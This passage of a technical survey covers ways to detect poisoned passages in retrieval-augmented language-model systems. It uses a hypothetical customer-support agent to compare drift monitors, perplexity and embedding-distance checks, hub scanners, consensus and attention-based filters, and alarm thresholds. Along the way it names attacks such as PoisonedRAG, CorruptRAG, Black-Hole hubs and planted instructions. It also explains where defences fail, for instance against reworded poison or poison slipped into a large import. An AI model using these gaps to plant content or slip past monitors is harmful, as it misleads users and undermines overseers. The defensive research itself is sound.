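A monitor can track changes over both short and long periods. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the retailer Target has used for over six months on product recommendations and search. Every four hours, a language model rates a sample of results from 1 to 10 for relevance. Software compares the latest average with the past seven days and warns if it has dropped by 1.5 points. To catch slower decline, it also compares the past seven days with the past thirty and warns if the drop is one point. A separate fixed set of examples helps show whether the rating model itself has changed.

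For the passage whose use grows by 2% a day, the slower comparison gives a constant ratio of 1.24, so detection still depends on the same kind of threshold. A 365-day window does better because, if the passage's use was steady before the growth began, its count on day 90 is 4.2 times the yearly average. The method works only if one window starts well before the change. Nesen and colleagues have not yet measured how quickly their drift checks respond or how often they raise false alarms, and they did not consider an attacker.

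A change-point test adds up small departures instead of judging each day separately. The classic example is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954. For a daily count *x*, with normal average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, it calculates

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + (x_t − μ)/σ − k)

and raises an alarm when *W* reaches a threshold *h*. The allowance *k* is subtracted every day, so ordinary ups and downs usually return the sum to zero, while a lasting rise accumulates. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), which uses the test to find hostile prompts, takes the last return to zero as an estimate of when the change began. The support company could compare that date with its record of imports.

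Suppose the growing passage starts at 10 retrievals a day, so that *σ* is about 3.2, and the company sets *k* to 0.5 and *h* to 5. If *μ* stays at 10 and we ignore chance variation, the alarm goes off on day 19, when the count has risen by just under half. With these settings, a single series of independent, bell-shaped counts gives a false alarm about once in 930 days. A million such series would give more than a thousand false alarms a day, so the test is better suited to a few hundred sources or subjects than to every passage. It would also raise an alarm for the legitimate warranty page.

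CUSUM also needs an average from before the change began. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) replayed conversations in which a language model's performance declined from the first turn, so there was no healthy period to measure. With the chance of a false alarm set at 5%, the best detector caught 6.7% of the later changes, hardly more than chance. In further tests without that early decline, the researchers developed detection rules on one model and applied them unchanged to two others. The CUSUM rule found 6 of 18 drifting conversations on one of those two and 1 of 18 on the other.

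A change in what people write is harder to express as one number than a change in counts. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that adjusts what it measures as texts arrive. At each step, it places a notional bet on how new texts differ from a calibration sample. Good bets increase its winnings, and it raises an alarm when they pass a limit. If nothing has changed, the bets should make no profit on average, so a limit of 1,000 means an average of roughly 1,000 texts or more before a false alarm.

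In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, calibration samples of 30 items were enough to control false alarms. The adaptive monitors detected changes faster than monitors with a fixed measure on restaurant reviews, bird photographs and clinical notes written before and after a software update. However, the share of reviews that mentioned a restaurant's ambiance rose from 52% to 88%, and one planted passage would change far fewer texts. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the calibration sample is clean and that the items are independent of each other, but an agent's repeated searches are not independent.

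### When the reference data already contain poison

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) found that detectors with a contaminated baseline usually miss more outliers rather than raise more false alarms.

Suppose the support company flags a passage only if fewer than 10 of 1,000 reference passages score at least as high, which gives a false-positive rate of about 1%. If the reference passages are all clean, the detector catches every poisoned passage that outscores all clean text. Now suppose 20 of the 1,000 are poisoned in the same way. A new poisoned passage is flagged only if it ranks in the top 10 of the 21 poisoned passages, so the chance of catching it falls to 10/21, or 48%. With 100 poisoned reference passages, it falls to 10/101, or 10%. In both cases no clean passage is flagged, so the detector appears to have improved because its false-positive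 rate has dropped to zero.

Deleting everything suspicious from the reference set also removes legitimate but unusual passages, which makes later legitimate passages of that kind look abnormal. The method in the 2025 study instead removes only the outliers that people confirm after checking a limited number of the most suspicious items, such as 50. For the support company, this may mean tracing 50 passages to their sources.

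Automatic cleaning requires assumptions about the attack. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) observes that most methods built to tolerate contamination need to know exactly what share of the data is bad, which the company does not know. In *Casting out Demons*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues train many small models on different portions of network data and have them vote on which items look like attacks. This should work well if an attack appears in only a few portions. A passage that has been in the corpus all year would be in most of them, so the models would probably classify it as normal.

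### Starting without a trusted history

A new deployment has no past queries to compare with. Target's monitor sends no drift alerts until its oldest record is three days old, which prevents noise but leaves those days uncovered. The support company can still build a baseline that does not depend on traffic. Before launch, its staff can trace the first documents to their sources, save that version of the corpus, and write reference questions with approved answers. From the first day, they can then compare every new document with the saved corpus and every changed answer with the approved one.

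A written description of the expected subjects can substitute for a history of past queries. *From Zero to Hero* (Reiss, Kour and colleagues, 2024) tested this on chatbots that had to recognise off-topic questions. One detector compared each query with the descriptions alone. Another used only the queries received so far, 5% of which were off-topic. A combined method assigned each query to its nearest description, then moved that subject's reference point to the median of the description and its assigned queries. The table shows AUROC averaged over the first tenth of the query stream and over the whole stream, for one of the two embedding models tested.

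| Test set | Descriptions only | Queries only, first tenth | Queries only, whole stream | Both, first tenth | Both, whole stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, 50 subjects | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Banking, 10 subjects | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Credit cards, 10 subjects | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

In the two smaller sets, the first tenth was only about 50 queries, and a detector that relied on them alone did much worse than one that relied on descriptions. The combined method was best or nearly best from the start. On the smaller banking set, replacing bare subject names in the descriptions with a sample question for each subject raised the score from 0.61 to 0.83, so sample questions are a reasonable starting point until real queries can replace them.

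Reiss and colleagues measured how well the detectors found off-topic questions, not poisoned passages. A customer's question that retrieves a false returns policy is still about an expected subject, so these detectors would treat it as normal. The company should keep the logs from its first weeks, not just the averages. If it later finds a passage that was poisoned from the start, it can remove that passage's retrievals and recalculate the baseline.

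## Choosing checks for documents and retrieved passages

A false returns policy does not make customers' questions look unusual, so the company also has to check the passages themselves. How much baseline it needs depends on what each check compares a passage with. Comparing a passage with the whole corpus requires a sample of clean documents or thousands of test searches, which the company must renew as the corpus changes. Comparing it with the other passages retrieved for the same question, or measuring its effect on the model, requires much less history, but these checks have to run while a customer waits.

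### Unusual wording and unusual embeddings

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For a passage of *n* tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

where *p* is the probability the model gives each token after processing the ones before it. If every token had a one-in-twenty chance, the perplexity would be 20. The company computes this once, when a passage enters the corpus, and flags passages that score far above trusted ones. The check costs one run of a small model per passage and needs no query log.

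Perplexity can expose strings of tuned characters, but not well-written falsehoods. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that drops the passage with the highest perplexity from a set of ten retrieved passages, one of them planted. With Mistral-7B answering multiple-choice news questions, the filter cut the success rate of planted instructions from 31% to 18%. PoisonedRAG's rate barely changed, from 30% to 32%. The rate for RAG Paradox, another attack that uses fluent false passages, rose from 41% to 55%, presumably because the filter was removing legitimate passages instead.

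Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TRIS* that this is because false passages written by language models are often more fluent than genuine web text. The support company would also have the opposite problem, since its lists of part numbers and error codes are genuine but hard to predict.

Flagging passages that match a question too closely doesn't work well either. Poisoned documents are often close to the target question, but so are relevant clean ones. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) warns that a simple classifier using only embeddings can confuse the two.

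*On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares a document with other documents instead of with the question. The paper reports that questions and the honest passages retrieved for them are less alike than one might expect. With the embedding model Contriever, medical questions and their top five textbook passages lay about 70° apart, where 90° would mean no similarity. A planted document that contains the question stays much closer to it and so is retrieved, but its embedding also points in a direction unusual for ordinary documents.

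To use this, the company collects clean documents for the questions it wants to protect, called the anchor set. It computes the average *μ* of their embeddings and their covariance *S*, which records how much they vary in each direction. Each new embedding *x* then gets the score

s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), with Σ = (1 − β)S + β (tr(S)/d) I

where *d* is the number of dimensions, tr(S) is the total variance, *I* is the identity matrix and *β* is a number between 0 and 1. Mixing in some equal variance for every direction keeps the calculation stable when the anchor set is small compared with *d*.

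This is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to departures from the average in directions where clean documents vary less. Suppose their standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 1 in another. A document 5 units from the average scores 0.25 if it departs in the first direction and 25 if it departs in the second. Thornton tested a different distance from the corpus average, one minus the cosine similarity, which does not adjust for how much clean documents vary in each direction.

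Xian and colleagues planted documents in three medical corpora of 126,000 to 2 million texts, using three embedding models, five sets of questions and five kinds of planted information. They report near-perfect detection in almost all 225 combinations. The method also filtered out more than 95% of PoisonedRAG's texts.

Their threshold is the 95th percentile of the anchor scores, so it flags about 5% of clean documents that resemble the anchor set. At that rate, a scan of the support agent's corpus would flag 50,000 clean passages. A threshold at the 99.9th percentile would flag about 1,000, but the company would need several thousand anchor documents to estimate it. It would also need anchor sets for many subjects, because a clean page about dishwashers may be far from a set of documents about returns. If the company changed its embedding model, it would have to recompute every anchor set.

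All the documents in the 225 combinations contained a question. Ordinary false statements need not contain one, and Zou and colleagues found that they often work as attacks. The score can also miss embeddings planted at the centre of a cluster, as in the Black-Hole attack. An embedding exactly at the average of the anchor set scores zero, so a threshold that flags only high scores would pass it.

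### Scanning for hubs

A scanner can look for such central embeddings by counting how often searches return each passage. It has to allow for natural hubs, which occur without any attacker. In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, a few items lie near many others, so searches return them far more often than average. The support agent's natural hubs might include a general page about contacting customer service.

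*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source scanner developed mainly at Cisco. The scanner runs 10,000 test searches, or probes. In the paper's tests, half the probes were the embeddings of randomly chosen stored items and half were the centres of clusters of items. The scanner retrieves the top 20 results for each probe and adds up each item's hits, giving more weight to high ranks and close matches.

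It then compares each item's hit rate *h* with the median:

score(i) = (hᵢ − median(h)) / MAD(h)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of the distances |hⱼ − median(h)|. The scanner uses medians because a large hub distorts the mean. Suppose five passages have 38, 40, 41, 43 and 3,000 hits. The mean is 632 and the standard deviation is 1,184, so the hub is only two standard deviations above the mean. The median is 41 and the MAD is 2, which gives the hub a score of about 1,480.

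The scanner combines this score with several others. One measures, from 0 to 1, how evenly an item's hits are spread over different subjects. Planted hubs meant to affect all queries scored 0.92, while those aimed at one subject scored 0.06. On a collection of food photographs, adding this measure to the hit score raised recall from 80% to 100% when analysts reviewed 0.2% of the items.

With all its measures switched on, the scanner found 90% of the planted hubs at the same review budget. It was tested on two image collections of about 5,000 items, each with ten planted hubs, and nine of the ten items it listed for review were hubs. With a list of twenty, it found the last hub, but precision fell to 50%. On a collection of about 5,000 financial texts, it found all five hubs in a list of five.

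For the support agent, reviewing 0.2% means reading 2,000 passages. Even if the list included 100 poisoned hubs, its precision would be only 5%. Habler and colleagues therefore also looked at the scores themselves, scanning a million MS MARCO passages without planting anything. The 99th percentile of the scores was 2.3, the 99.9th was 5.0, and no passage reached 10. The planted hubs in the small collections had scored 13 to 17, so the researchers suggest investigating anything above 10.

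This audit is good evidence that natural hubs seldom get extreme scores, but weaker evidence that planted hubs would stand out in a corpus of that size. The 10,000 probes produce 200,000 hits, an average of 40 per item in the small collections and 0.2 per passage in the large one. At least 800,000 of the million passages would have no hits, so the median and the MAD would both be zero, and the formula as written would divide by zero. The company needs a version that handles this, perhaps by using many more probes or by taking the median only over passages with at least one hit.

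Natural hubs can also keep poisoned items off the review list. In one test, Habler and colleagues included 15 harmless hubs alongside ten planted hubs aimed at one subject. The harmless hubs filled all ten places on the list, so recall was zero, although the AUROC was 0.995. The AUROC can stay high because, in a collection of 5,000, 15 clean items that outscore all the poison lower it by only 0.003.

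When the researchers restricted the probes to the targeted subject, the scanner found all ten planted hubs. The company wouldn't know which subject was targeted, so it would have to scan each one. With 50 subjects and 20 passages per list, staff would have to do 1,000 reviews. The company could shorten the lists by leaving out hubs that staff have already approved, as long as a passage returns to the list whenever its text or embedding changes.

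Detection gets worse as poison makes up more of the corpus. The table shows AUROC for the hit score alone.

| Collection | Up to 2% poison | 5% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioned photographs (MS-COCO) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Food photographs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Financial texts | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Medical abstracts | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Program code | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

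Habler and colleagues explain that the poison shifts the distribution the scanner measures it against. The planted items also compete with each other for the 20 places in each result, which lowers the count for each one. But poisoning 10% of the support agent's corpus would take 100,000 passages, and the company should notice an import that large without a scanner.

The choice of probes matters even for a small attack. Li and colleagues, who devised the Black-Hole attack, tested a similar scanner with probes drawn from stored documents. The scanner removed most of the poison placed near the documents but missed much of the poison nearer to real queries, because users' questions and stored documents tend to occupy different regions of the embedding space.

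The support company can reduce this problem by using customers' questions as probes. Its log already lists the top ten passages for 10,000 searches a day, so counting hits requires no new searches. But a count cannot single out the planted passage about opened laptops, which appears in only two searches a day. It also cannot find a passage retrieved only by a trigger phrase that no probe contains.

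### Comparing the passages retrieved for one question

For a rarely asked question, the company can compare a passage with the others that the same search returned. This check needs little or no traffic history, so it can work on the first day, and a surge of questions after a product recall does not disrupt it.

TrustRAG, a 2025 defence, first divides the retrieved passages into two clusters by their embeddings and flags the denser one. The reasoning is that passages written to push the same answer to the same question resemble each other more than honest passages do. An optional later step uses a language model to check whether the passages are consistent with what the model learned in training.

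Bin Munir and colleagues tested TrustRAG without that later step, planting five passages per question and retrieving fifty. The attack success rate fell from 67% to 2% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 11% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 20% on MS MARCO. The clustering step can miss a single planted passage, because there are no others for it to form a dense cluster with. It can also flag legitimate near-copies, such as the same warranty terms in three manuals, because they do form a dense cluster.

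Bin Munir and colleagues propose TRIS, a defence that applies the opposite rule. It embeds the retrieved passages again with a different model, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest. This is sensible when five of fifty retrieved passages are poisoned, but if only five are retrieved and all are poisoned, it could keep poisoned passages. TRIS also discards any passage whose opening words largely repeat the question, which catches the basic version of PoisonedRAG but not a reworded one. The two steps take about 12 milliseconds per query.

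TRIS can add a contradiction check. A language model answers the question without any documents, then summarises what each passage claims and judges whether the claim agrees with its own answer, contradicts it or leaves the matter uncertain. The system drops a passage only if it clearly contradicts the model's answer and shows no evidence of a legitimate update. When the planted passages on Natural Questions did not repeat the question word for word, this check lowered the attack success rate from 32% to 15% and raised accuracy by 18 percentage points. It added 16 to 19 seconds per query.

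A contradiction check works best on public facts that have not changed since the model's training. The support agent's model was probably not trained on the company's rule on opened laptops, so it has no reliable answer to compare with the passage. Without the exception for legitimate updates, the check would reject every new policy. But CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG phrase their false claims as updates, so the exception could let them through.

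Other checks rely on agreement between passages, so the model does not need to know the answer already. RobustRAG, for instance, has the model answer from each passage separately, then keeps the keywords that appear in more answers than the assumed number of poisoned passages. Ten passages therefore require ten answers before the final one. The method fails on questions that need facts from several passages, because no single passage contains the answer.

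Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, compare the passages' effects on a separate model, called the surrogate encoder. The encoder processes the question alone and then the question with each passage in turn. For passage *i*, the change in its internal state is

δᵢ = hᵢ − h₀

where h₀ is the state for the question alone and hᵢ the state with the passage added. The method keeps only the dimensions that respond strongly and shrinks unusually large changes, so that no passage dominates. It then subtracts the average change, because all the passages share a subject and the differences between their claims are what matters. The result for each passage is a list of numbers, zᵢ.

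The method then takes the geometric median of these results as their centre, because one extreme passage could pull an ordinary average towards it. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the zᵢ. On a line, it is the ordinary median.

Each passage gets a score that combines its distance from the centre with its average distance from its nearest neighbours. The score includes the neighbours because a poisoned passage can lie in roughly the right direction without any honest passage close to it. The method sets a cut-off from the spread of the scores and passes on the closest passages, up to half of those retrieved, rounded up (three out of five, for example).

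Quan and colleagues prove that this selection contains no poison if three conditions hold: poisoned passages make up less than half of the retrieved set, the honest passages have similar effects on the encoder, and every poisoned passage differs from every honest one by a large enough margin. The proof assumes this margin, and Quan and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim every factually wrong document meets it.

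They therefore also tested the method on three models and three benchmarks, with one poisoned passage among ten. The table gives the range over the nine combinations.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG success | Accuracy with no attack | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32–61% | 69–86% | 0.5 |
| RobustRAG | 3–34% | 55–87% | 2.4–3.6 |
| TrustRAG | 8–24% | 68–89% | 2.5–2.8 |
| RAGSentinel | 3–11% | 61–82% | 0.9–1.2 |

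RAGSentinel was the most consistent against the attack and the fastest of these defences, but it sometimes lowered accuracy when there was no attack. With a Llama model, accuracy fell from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 86% to 72% on MS MARCO. RAGSentinel discards at least half of the passages, which probably explains some of the drop, because HotpotQA questions require more than one passage.

The defence weakened quickly as the number of poisoned passages increased. The attack succeeded on fewer than 14% of questions when two of the ten passages were poisoned, but with four or more, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one.

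A check that relies only on agreement between passages cannot reliably identify which ones are poisoned. Suppose three of the support agent's five passages give a returns period of sixty days and two give fourteen. An attacker could have planted either group. The pattern of agreement is the same in both cases, so the check must keep the same group in both, and in one case that group is the poisoned one. Identifying the poisoned group requires outside information, such as provenance.

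PoisonedRAG's five passages could fill all five of the support agent's retrieval slots, leaving no clean passages to compare them with. The company could retrieve more passages for the check than it gives to the model. It would need at least eleven to keep five poisoned ones in the minority, and the extra passages help only if they address the same point. For a rarely asked question, there may be only one clean page that does.

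Legitimate changes cause a similar problem. On the day the company shortens its returns period, one new notice may contradict four older pages. A consensus check would probably discard the notice and leave the agent with the outdated rule.

### Measuring how the model uses a passage

A poisoned passage has to influence the answer to do harm, and some checks look for that influence inside the model. When a language model produces a token, it gives each earlier token an attention weight, which affects how much the earlier token contributes. Choudhary and colleagues argue that if one of ten retrieved passages changes the answer, the model probably gives that passage an unusually large share of attention.

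Their attention-variance filter lets the model answer and then adds up the attention that the answer's tokens gave to passage *t*:

score(t) = Σᵢ Σⱼ A(i, j)

A(i, j) is the attention weight from answer token *i* to passage token *j*, averaged over all attention heads. The sum can include every token in the passage, or only the five or ten with the most attention so that long passages don't score higher because of their length. The filter converts each passage's score to a percentage of the total for all retrieved passages, then calculates the variance of these percentages. If the variance is above a threshold, the filter removes the passage with the highest percentage and repeats the process, up to a preset number of removals.

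Most of the experiments use a threshold of 26.2, which is the mean variance plus one standard deviation on clean passages from one set of news questions. With ten passages, an even split gives each one 10% and a variance of zero. If one passage takes 28% and the other nine take 8% each, the variance is (18² + 9 × 2²)/10 = 36, which is above the threshold, so the filter removes the 28% passage. A system that retrieves five passages would need its own threshold.

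Choudhary and colleagues also define a game that measures how well an attack hides. A referee picks a question and prepares two sets of retrieved passages, one clean and one containing poison. The defender receives both in random order, without access to the rest of the corpus, and must name the poisoned set. The defender's advantage is

advantage = |P(defender wins) − ½|

A defender who guesses at random has an advantage of zero, and a perfect defender has an advantage of ½. An attack is *τ*-stealthy if no defender with realistic computing power can gain an advantage greater than *τ*. One successful detector is enough to prove that an attack is not stealthy, but if a detector fails, a better one may still catch the attack.

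The researchers' defender picks the set with the higher attention variance. It won 78% of the time on average, an advantage of 0.28. Its win rate ranged from 99% for planted instructions on Llama 2 to 41%, worse than guessing, in one test of PoisonedRAG on Llama 3.1. These figures cover only attacks that had changed the answer of an unprotected system. The game is also easier than real monitoring, because the company has only one set of passages and no clean version to compare it with.

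In the main tests of the filter, one of ten passages was poisoned. The tests covered five language models, three question sets and two attacks, PoisonedRAG and planted instructions. Without a defence, the average attack success rate was between 22% and 33%, depending on the question set. The filter reduced this to about 7% when it counted attention to every token in a passage. The paper's own averages are lower, 4.8–6.6%, because they use the best of three settings in each case.

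The filter raises too many false alarms to work as a detector by itself. It removed a passage from 24% of clean retrievals on average, which would mean 2,400 alarms a day for the support agent. False alarms matter less if the filter removes passages without alerting anyone, since losing one legitimate passage in ten rarely changes the answer. Accuracy without an attack fell by 4 to 6 percentage points.

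The filter depends on three assumptions that Choudhary and colleagues state. Less than half of the retrieved set must be poisoned, because several poisoned passages would share the attention and lower the variance. At least two honest passages must support the correct answer. If only one does, it may attract most of the attention, and the filter may remove it. The attack must also target the content of an answer, so the filter remains untested against attacks that target an agent's actions, such as issuing a refund.

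The method also needs the model's attention weights, which providers of hosted models usually keep private. For GPT-4o, the researchers measured attention in Mistral-7B instead. This still worked fairly well, but it requires running a second model. In either case, the check can run only after the model has drafted an answer, so an agent would have to wait for the result before acting.

Another way to use the model's internal behaviour is to train a classifier on examples of poisoned and clean retrievals. RevPRAG uses activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. D-SCAN, the method in *When Context Bites* (2026), uses summary statistics of the attention pattern, such as its variance and entropy (how evenly it is spread). Its linear classifier adds little computation and can identify the passage responsible.

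These methods need labelled training examples rather than a history of customers' queries, and a change of model would probably require new examples. The examples also determine what the classifier learns to recognise. *When Context Bites* compares D-SCAN with RevPRAG on sets of five passages. Half the test sets contain two poisoned passages from PoisonedRAG. A classifier that does well on this test may still miss a single poisoned passage written in another style, and its precision would be far lower where almost every retrieval is clean.

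TRACE, described in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), does not need labelled examples. It measures how strongly each token in the retrieved passages influences the answer, looks for influential tokens that recur, and checks whether those tokens really affect the model's prediction. If several passages push the same false answer, TRACE can reveal that answer. The company could then search the whole corpus for other passages that contain it.

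TRACE becomes less sensitive when few of the retrieved passages are poisoned, because it relies on repetition. The paper argues that an attacker who plants fewer passages also succeeds less often. That was true of PoisonedRAG, but CorruptRAG usually succeeds with a single passage. TRACE's thresholds are also fixed counts, so a system that retrieves five passages would need different settings from one that retrieves twenty. The attention filter works best with one poisoned passage and TRACE with several, so they could complement each other.

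### Matching the checks to the attacks

The support company can run the corpus checks overnight and compare retrieved passages during a conversation. RAGSentinel's delay of about a second may be acceptable before a refund, even if it is too long to add to every question. The checks that use attention or activations are practical mainly if the company runs its own model.

Published tests of these checks mostly involve question-targeted attacks and hubs, so the entries for triggers and memory injection in this table are largely inferences from how each check works.

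| Check | Question-targeted | Trigger-activated | Broad (hubs) | Memory injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Misses fluent falsehoods | May catch an odd phrase or tuned string | Depends on the attached text, not the embedding | Misses plausible notes; may catch a tuned string |
| Distance from clean documents | Good if the passage contains the question | Promising, because planted entries lie far from ordinary ones | Can miss embeddings near the centre of a cluster | Weak for an ordinary-looking note |
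| Hub scanner | Misses rarely retrieved passages | Misses them unless a probe contains the trigger | Good if probes resemble real queries and poison is a small share | Weak, though a scan of one subject may help |
| TrustRAG's clustering | Good for several similar passages, weak for one | Fails if planted examples fill every slot | Fails where poison dominates the results | Weak for a single note |
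| Contradiction with the model's knowledge | Good for settled public facts, weak for company policy | Weak if the poison is a harmful action instead of a false fact | Good only where the attached text contradicts public facts | Weak for facts about one customer |
| RAGSentinel's consensus | Good while honest passages on the same point are the majority | Fails if planted examples fill every slot | Fails where poison dominates the results | Useful if several genuine memories cover the subject |
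| Attention filter | Good for one poisoned passage among many | Fails if planted examples share the attention | Weak where several hubs appear together | May catch a single false note |
| RevPRAG and D-SCAN | Good if the attack resembles the training examples | Needs training examples with triggers | Needs training examples of this kind | Needs training examples from memory |
| TRACE | Good if several passages push one answer | May work if planted examples repeat one action | Weak if the passages push different answers | Weak for a single note |

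## Setting alarm thresholds and testing the detector

Most of these checks score each passage, and the company must decide how high a score should trigger a review by staff. A threshold that looks strict in a published test can still produce more false alarms than staff can review, because poison is far rarer in a real corpus than in the test.

### Why most alarms are false

Let *π* be the prevalence, the share of passages that are poisoned, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. In a corpus of *N* passages, the detector flags *Nπr* poisoned passages and *N*(1 − *π*)*f* clean ones. Precision is the poisoned share of everything flagged, and *N* cancels:

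precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose 10 of the support agent's 1,000,000 passages are poisoned, and a detector has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. On average it finds 9.5 of the 10 and flags about 10,000 clean passages. Its precision is 0.095%, so the staff would read about 1,050 passages for each poisoned one they find.

For half the alarms to be real, the two terms in the denominator must be equal, which requires

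f = πr / (1 − π) ≈ 0.001%

That is about a thousand times lower than the rate in the example. Perfect recall would hardly help, since it would add only half a passage to the hits on average. The table gives the precision for other cases, with recall fixed at 95%.

| Poisoned passages per million | 1% false positives | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% | 49% |
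| 100 | 0.9% | 9% | 49% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 49% | 90% | 99% |

The company does not know which row it is in, so it should judge a detector on several.

Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer intrusions in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small installation that logs a million audit records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach the lower rate and still catch more than half of the intrusions.

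Because poisoned passages are so rare, the absence of an alarm is less reassuring than it seems. Axelsson noted that even a poor detector is almost always right when it raises no alarm. A detector that never flagged anything would classify about 99.999% of the support agent's passages correctly.

The company can raise precision with the same detector by scanning only the passages that are more likely to be poisoned. If all ten poisoned passages were among 20,000 that outsiders supplied last week, scanning only those 20,000 would give about 200 false alarms and a precision of 4.5%. The scan would miss any poison planted earlier or by an employee.

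Requiring two checks to agree also reduces false positives, but by less if the checks tend to flag the same clean passages. If each had a 1% false-positive rate and their errors were independent, both would flag only 0.01% of clean passages. But a page of part numbers, for example, may have both unusual wording and an unusual embedding, so both checks could flag it. If half the clean passages that one check flags are also flagged by the other, the joint rate is 0.5%.

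### A fixed threshold or a daily budget

Axelsson assumed that the installation had one security officer, who had other duties and could respond to only a few alarms. He expected that if most alarms were false, the officer would learn to ignore them all, even with enough time to investigate each one. The company could therefore work out how many passages its staff have time to read each day, and have them read that many of the highest-scoring ones.

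Suppose the staff can read 50 passages a day. If 5,000 passages are new or changed on an ordinary day, a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate also gives them about 50 to read. Reviewing a fixed number of passages and using a fixed threshold produce different workloads when the company imports a large dataset.

| | Ordinary day | Import day |
|---|---|---|
| New or changed passages | 5,000 | 100,000 |
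| False alarms at the fixed threshold | 50 | 1,000 |
| Passages read under the budget | 50 | 50 |
| Rank of a poisoned passage that outscores 99.5% of clean ones | about 26th | about 501st |

The fixed threshold flags the poisoned passage on both days, but on the import day the passage joins a queue that takes 20 days to clear. With the budget, the staff read the passage on the ordinary day but never see it on the import day. An attacker could plant text during a large import to exploit this. Unusual but harmless passages can also use up a budget, as harmless hubs did in the test of the hub scanner.

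A budget needs only a ranking, so it still works if a software change shifts all the scores. A threshold would flag too much if the scores rose and too little if they fell. The company can combine the methods by using a threshold to raise alarms, reading the highest-scoring ones first, and keeping unread alarms in the queue. It should track the length of the queue as closely as the recall, because an alarm gives no protection until someone reads it.

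Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, derive a threshold from costs, using a standard rule of decision theory. If a passage has probability *p* of being poisoned, letting it through costs *p* × C_miss on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*) × C_block. Blocking is cheaper when

p ≥ 1 / (1 + C_miss/C_block)

If a false refund rule does 20 times as much damage as a wrongly withheld page, the company should block any passage with at least a 4.8% chance of being poisoned. In the opening example, an average flagged passage has a 0.095% chance of being poisoned, so an alarm alone would not justify blocking it.

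The rule needs scores that are accurate probabilities. Kumar and Sahaym compared it with a plain 50% cut-off and with a version that also weighed the source. All three made identical decisions in 12 of 26 test conditions, though in two of those 12, equal costs made the rule the same as the 50% cut-off by definition. Nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold between them did not change the decisions. Kumar and Sahaym traced this to the way researchers had written the poison.

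### Shortcuts in published tests

PoisonedRAG puts the target question, word for word, into every planted passage, so a detector can score well by matching the question without detecting the false claim. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences and could verify that eight used poison of this kind. Five others used poison with a telltale length or repeated text, two used poison with neither kind of cue, and six did not include enough detail to tell. Twelve of the 21 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence would use in practice.

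One of the five was the test of D-SCAN, the classifier based on attention patterns. The poisoned passages in that test had 119–162 words, and the clean ones all had 100. Counting words was enough for an AUROC of 0.999, so a high score on that test is not evidence that D-SCAN detects anything other than passage length.

To find out how much such cues matter, Kumar and Sahaym ran ten defences on the same retrieved passages from four collections, covering general knowledge, medicine, finance and law. They then removed one construction cue at a time and left the false claim unchanged. The cleanest test used the general-knowledge collection, built from Natural Questions, because its poison was PoisonedRAG's own text. After they removed the question from the planted passages, the search still returned 93% of them for their target questions.

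The table shows how the main defences performed at their own thresholds. The RAGuard listed is a filter by Cheng and colleagues, unrelated to the defence of the same name mentioned earlier. The last row is a reference check that looks for the question and little else.

| Detector | Poison missed, question present | Poison missed, question removed | False positives, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
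| Perplexity | 100% | 100% | 0.5%, 0.5% |
| RAGuard filter (Cheng) | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5%, 6.1% |
| DRS, an embedding-distance check | 85.4% | 93.0% | 15.4%, 16.4% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 7.0% | 14.9%, 15.3% |
| RAGDefender, a clustering filter | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5%, 11.7% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's trained classifier | 1.5% | 11.8% | 1.0%, 1.4% |
| Question check only | 0% | 88.2% | 2.5%, 2.3% |

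When the question was present, only the one-line check and TrustRAG missed nothing, and the one-line check raised fewer false alarms. Without the question, the RAGuard filter's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758.

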